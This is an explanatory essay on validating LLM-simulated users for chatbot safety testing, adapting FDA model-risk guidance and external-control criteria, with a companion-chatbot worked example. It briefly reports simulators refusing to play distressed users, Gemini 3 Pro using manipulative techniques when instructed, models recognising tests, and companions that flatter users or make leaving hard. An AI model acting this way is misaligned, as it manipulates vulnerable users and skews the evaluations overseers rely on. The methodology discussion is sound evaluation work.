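How accurate a simulated user must be depends on the decision the developer will use it to make. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) turns this idea into a seven-step procedure for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't cover tests of chatbots, but most of the procedure would work for them too.

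### Context of use and model risk

The company has to:

1. define the question the model will help to answer
2. define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and whether other evidence will also help to answer the question
3. assess the model risk
4. plan how to show that the model is credible for that use
5. carry out the plan
6. report the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

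Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's two invented examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction, so the decision consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

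In the other example, a model examines pictures of vials to check that they contain the right amount of an injectable drug. The wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the contents of a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the model risk to medium.

The symptom chatbot's makers could use the same simulated patients in a low-risk or a high-risk way. If they use the simulation only to choose which warnings to test on people, it has little influence on the release decision. If they base the release decision on the simulation alone, the model risk is as high as in the hospital example. A developer who calls a simulator "validated" therefore needs to say what use it was validated for.

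The FDA asks for more evidence when the model risk is higher. The company should test the model on data that nobody used to build it, perhaps from a different trial or health system, and report confidence intervals. For a simulated user, the test data would be human conversations that nobody used to write its prompt or train it. A company that starts with a pre-trained model should also specify what data that model was trained on. Most chatbot developers couldn't specify this for a simulator they rent from another company.

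If the evidence is insufficient, the company can add other evidence to rely less on the model, test or develop the model further, add safeguards, try a different kind of model, or revise or abandon the planned use. With simulated patients, adding other evidence will usually mean recruiting people.

The first three steps draw on ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that engineers wrote it for physics-based models. Someone modeling the stresses in an artificial hip can rely on well-tested equations that also apply to new designs. Nobody has such equations for how a lonely person will respond to a chatbot, so the evidence for a simulated user has to come almost entirely from comparisons with people.

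The guidance still seems to be a draft almost two years after it came out. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as one in February, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version between 12 January and 20 October 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that the agency's drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical studies. But turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI work uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

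### From external controls to simulated users

The seven steps help a developer decide how much evidence it needs, but the criteria for external controls are more useful for deciding what to check. The EMA says some of these criteria, including exchangeability and compatible measurements, also matter for other uses of outside data. The last column of the table below is an inference from the drug rules, since no regulator seems to have applied them to simulated users.

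| Criterion | External control | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Matched population | Patients meet the trial's entry rules and resemble its participants | Personas reflect the product's real users, and each group behaves like its human counterpart |
| Same outcome measure | Researchers use the same definition and timing in both groups | The same rules score human and simulated conversations, and people supply any outcome that occurs after the chat |
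| Advance protocol | The company fixes the data source, outcome and analysis before the trial | The developer fixes the simulator, prompts, personas, judge and pass mark before testing the new system |
| Record of alternatives | The company lists every database it examined | The developer lists every simulator and prompt it tried, with the results |
| Time zero | Follow-up starts at the same point for both groups | Simulated and real users start at the same point in their use of the product |
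| Later events | Records show other treatments that patients start | The simulation allows for web searches, calls to friends and other chatbots |
| Dropout | The company reports missing data and tests its effect | The developer reports failed runs and compares when real and simulated users quit |
| Change over time | Patients come from the same period where possible | The developer keeps one simulator version, or retests the old system with the new version |
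| Access to records | The regulator receives data on every patient | The reviewer receives all prompts, settings, transcripts and scores |

Simulated users can meet some of these criteria more easily than external controls. A developer can write the protocol before any data exist, give a reviewer every transcript without exposing anyone's medical history, and hide from the judge which system produced each conversation.

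Simulations are so easy to repeat that a record of the alternative prompts tried matters more than it would in a clinical trial. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 10% chance of passing a test with any one simulator prompt. If the developer tries 20 prompts and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Results from similar prompts would be correlated, which would lower that figure. The FDA asks drug companies to date and explain any change to their analysis plan, and a developer could do the same for changes to its prompts.

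Time zero can be set too late if the persona describes an established user. If an evaluator tells the simulator that it has talked to a companion chatbot every night for six months, the simulation leaves out people who had a bad experience and quit in the first week. This is the same mistake as leaving out patients who died before they could start a drug.

Dropout is harder to notice in a simulation than in a clinical trial, because the simulator may have refused to hold the missing conversations. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with users in severe distress. The chatbot gives a harmful reply to 20% of the distressed users and 2% of the others, so the overall rate is 3.8%. If the simulator refuses to simulate 60 of the distressed users, the remaining 940 conversations contain about 26 harmful replies, and the measured rate falls to 2.8%.

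A change of simulator can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the old chatbot gave harmful replies in 8% of conversations last year, and the new one does so in 6% this year, with a newer simulator. If the developer reruns the old chatbot with the newer simulator and gets 5%, the new chatbot is worse, even though the first two figures made it look safer. The FDA similarly says that when an AI model is used over time, a change may require the company to repeat some of its checks.

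Matching the population is the hardest criterion to meet. A developer can give the personas the right mix of ages and countries and still get the wrong behaviour, as happened with speakers of African American Vernacular English in the customer-service tests. The developer therefore needs conversations with real people from each important group.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An external control supplies only the outcomes of people who didn't receive the new drug, and researchers can look for those outcomes in existing records. A simulated user has to react to a new chatbot, and no records of real reactions exist if nobody has used it yet. The developer can check the simulator against conversations with the previous version, but this check becomes less informative the more the new version differs from the old.

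A developer could instead give the chatbot to real people and simulate the control group. That would be closer to what drug companies do, but it would save little. Drug companies struggle to recruit control patients because those patients want the drug, whereas people in a chatbot study's control group can carry on with their lives. Exposing people to the new system is the expensive and potentially harmful part of the study, and the developer hopes to simulate it.

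A second difficulty is that safety claims usually take the form "no worse than the previous version", and the FDA doesn't recommend external controls for such claims. Simulation reduces the risk that the groups being compared differ, because the same simulated users can talk to both versions. But tests with these users may not be sensitive enough to show that one version is worse.

In Wang and Hu's reliance experiment, whether an answer sounded confident or unsure affected Mistral Small only 41% as much as it affected people. If a simulator shrank the difference between two chatbots by the same proportion, a real ten-point rise in reliance on bad advice would look like a rise of about four points, and the new chatbot would pass a test that allowed a rise of five. Other simulators exaggerate effects, so a developer can't assume that the error will overstate the risk.

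ICH's guideline on control groups uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Developers could check for something similar by including a chatbot they know to be worse, such as a version they withdrew after complaints. If the simulation finds no difference between that chatbot and the current version, then finding none between the current and new versions is very weak evidence that those two are equivalent. Google DeepMind's manipulation study included a comparison of this kind, and the simulation detected that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative techniques when instructed to. This shows that the simulation can detect differences in what the model writes, but not that it can detect differences in how the model affects its users.

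The simulator may also share training data or faults with the system it tests, whereas patients in a registry have no such connection to a new drug. The chatbot, the simulated user and the judge may all be the same model, or models trained on much the same text. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies, 60 of them because of a fault that the judge shares. If the judge misses all of those and a fifth of the other 40, it will flag only 32 of the 100.

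Using models from different companies helps with some of these problems, such as simulators' bias towards their own model in *EIBench*, but not with mistakes the models share, like those Zerhoudi found. Only human users and human judges can provide an independent check.

### Finding a failure and showing safety

For the most part, a simulation can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, or how often people would encounter one.

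A simulation can reveal failures only in the chatbot's replies. It can suggest, but not confirm, harm to a person.

No test of limited size can show that failures are absent. If an evaluator runs n independent conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. For 50,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 0.006%, which would allow up to 600 failures a week in a service with ten million weekly conversations. For a study with 500 people and no failures, the limit is 0.6%.

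That limit applies to real users in the human study, however, and only to simulated users in the simulation. Suppose a share u of real conversations are of a kind that the simulator never produces, and that it represents the rest perfectly. The chatbot might fail in every one of the missing conversations, so

highest plausible real failure rate = (1 − u) × limit from the simulation + u

If u is 1%, the limit rises from 0.006% to just over 1%. Adding more simulated conversations can't bring it below 1%.

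The claim about rates is too strong if the developer also has data from people. It could sort real conversations by type, find out how common each type is, and calculate

failure rate = Σₖ (share of real conversations of type k) × (simulated failure rate for type k)

Suppose 2% of real conversations mention self-harm, and the chatbot fails in 10% of simulated conversations that mention it and 0.1% of those that don't. Weighting these rates by the real proportions gives an estimated overall failure rate of 0.2% + 0.098%, or about 0.3%. Without weighting, a test in which half the conversations mention self-harm would have given about 5%. The weighted estimate assumes that the chatbot treats real and simulated users alike within each type of conversation. Gemini 3 Pro didn't in Google DeepMind's study, so developers need to check that assumption on a human sample.

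### Rules on simulated users

No regulator or standards body seems to have set requirements for a language model that plays a user. The FDA has come closest with its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. In the paper, the FDA asks for views on what Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) calls a "competency-based approach", which would resemble the way doctors qualify.

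*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get such devices approved, describes the proposals in detail. A device would first be tested on benchmarks that don't involve patients. These might measure how quickly the device recognises a developing emergency, whether it strays from its role in a long conversation, and how well it serves people with different dialects and levels of literacy. Many of these tests need someone or something to play the patient, so companies will probably want to use simulated users.

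Benchmarking may miss problems in how people use a device, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains. The FDA is therefore also considering "clinical confirmation", which could take five forms:

- testing the device on earlier patients' real messages
- running it alongside normal care without showing anyone its output
- having it talk to trained actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
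- running a new study with patients.

The actors are the closest equivalent to simulated users. They also play a part, but they can misunderstand the device or lose patience with it as other people do. Innolitics reports that companies could add synthetic data when they have too few real patient messages. The FDA would also allow a language model to grade a device's answers if the grading model was independent of both the device's maker and the underlying model's developer. The paper doesn't appear to set a similar condition for a model that plays the patient, though the reasons for independence apply there too.

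Companies would have to fix the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the experts and the pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The same requirement applies to an external control.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a policy, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened, so it is a poor substitute for earlier testing when one failure could be fatal. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

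According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI devices in 2024 and digital mental-health devices in November 2025. No rule on simulated users seems to have followed from either meeting. The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, by the time RAPS published *GenAI*. Any resulting rules would apply only to medical devices, so a companion chatbot sold for friendship might not be covered, even if many of its users are depressed.

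The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers a wider range of systems. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models have to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The possible methods it lists include simulations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). The code calls for rigorous evaluations in general terms, but apparently has no specific test of whether simulated people resemble real ones.

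### Using real conversations instead

A developer that already has users can avoid some of these problems. It can take recent conversations, stop each one just before the chatbot's reply, have a new version of the chatbot write that reply, and count the harmful replies. The messages come from real people, and each topic appears as often as it does in normal use. The new version is also less likely to recognise the test. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is possible for a popular product.

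This method works only one reply ahead. The user's next message responded to the old version, so the developer can't know how that person would have answered the new one. The method will therefore miss harms that build up over many messages, such as mutual flattery. Current users may also differ from the people a new feature will attract, and the transcripts don't record what anyone did after closing the app.

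Outside evaluators usually can't see these conversations, because developers have to protect their users' privacy. These evaluators can use public collections such as WildChat. But people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who confide in a companion chatbot, and newer models may have been trained on the public data.

### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with a million users, many of whom use it for emotional support. The company has built a new version that remembers everything users have told it. It worries that this version will overlook hints of suicidal thoughts, and that some users will become so attached to it that they withdraw from their friends.

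The table lists four ways the company could use simulated users. The ratings follow the FDA's method, but both the ratings and the human evidence in the last column are inferences, not published requirements.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk | Human evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Low, if people check each one | Low | Low | Experts' review of the transcripts |
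| Ranking versions for a human test | Medium | Medium | Medium | Earlier versions that both people and simulated users compared |
| Estimating a harm rate | High | High | High | A randomised study that measures the harm |
| Clearing release | High if the simulation decides alone, low beside a human trial | High | High alone, medium beside a human trial | A randomised comparison of the old and new versions, and monitoring after release |

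To find failures, the company can simulate thousands of users who hint at suicidal thoughts in different ways. Clinicians then read the worst transcripts and decide whether each reply was harmful and whether a real user might have written the messages that led to it. The FDA says that when people work with a model, companies should evaluate the people and the model together. The company could plant 20 known faults in a test version and count how many the simulator and clinicians find together. If they find 12, then finding no faults in the new version is only weak evidence that it has none.

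If the company starts to treat a search that found no failures as a reason to release the new version, it needs the evidence listed in the last row of the table.

Ranking is useful when the company has several candidate versions and can test only two with people. It requires a record of earlier versions that were ranked using both people and simulated users. If the simulation picked the safer version in nine of ten earlier pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 56% to almost 100%, so ten pairs are too few to tell whether it is excellent or only slightly better than chance. Even so, this evidence may be enough for deciding which versions to test next.

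The earlier comparisons must also have measured the same outcome as the safety evaluation. In the PRISM-X study, GPT-4o predicted the chatbots' overall popularity well, but the most popular companion may be the one that flatters users or makes it hardest to leave. A simulator's success at predicting preferences therefore doesn't justify using it to rank versions by the harm they cause.

To estimate how many people will withdraw from their friends, the company has to ask real users about their social lives over several months. Suppose 5% withdraw over that period with the old version and 7% with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed is

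participants per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / 0.02²

This comes to about 2,210 people in each group. If simulated answers correlated at 0.3 with people's answers, a human-corrected estimate would require about 200 fewer people per group.

The company needs even more people to justify a release, because it wants to show that the new version is not much worse than the old one. If 5% of people withdraw with either version, and the company would accept a rise of no more than one percentage point, it needs about 7,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. That is a large study for psychology, but it would include only 1.5% of the company's users. Drug regulators consider external controls mainly when a randomised trial is difficult, which will seldom be the case for a company that can randomly assign its own users to two versions.

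The company may reasonably object that the study would take months and that it might have built another version by then. It could instead give the new version to a small random group of people who consent, keep the old version available, and expand the group only if no harm appears. This would resemble the FDA's proposal to accept early evidence in exchange for later monitoring, except that the company would keep the random control group. The company should exclude people at high risk from the first stage, but then it can't assume that the early results apply to them.

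Even this trial would be too small for the rarest harms. If one user in 10,000 attempts suicide during the study, fewer than one case would be expected among 7,500 people, so the trial would almost certainly not detect a doubling of the risk. For such harms, the company has to rely on how the chatbot responds to people in danger. It can test these responses with simulated users and real conversations before release, and monitor them afterwards. If the new version encourages simulated users to harm themselves and clinicians confirm that the replies are dangerous, the company should hold it back without waiting for a human trial.
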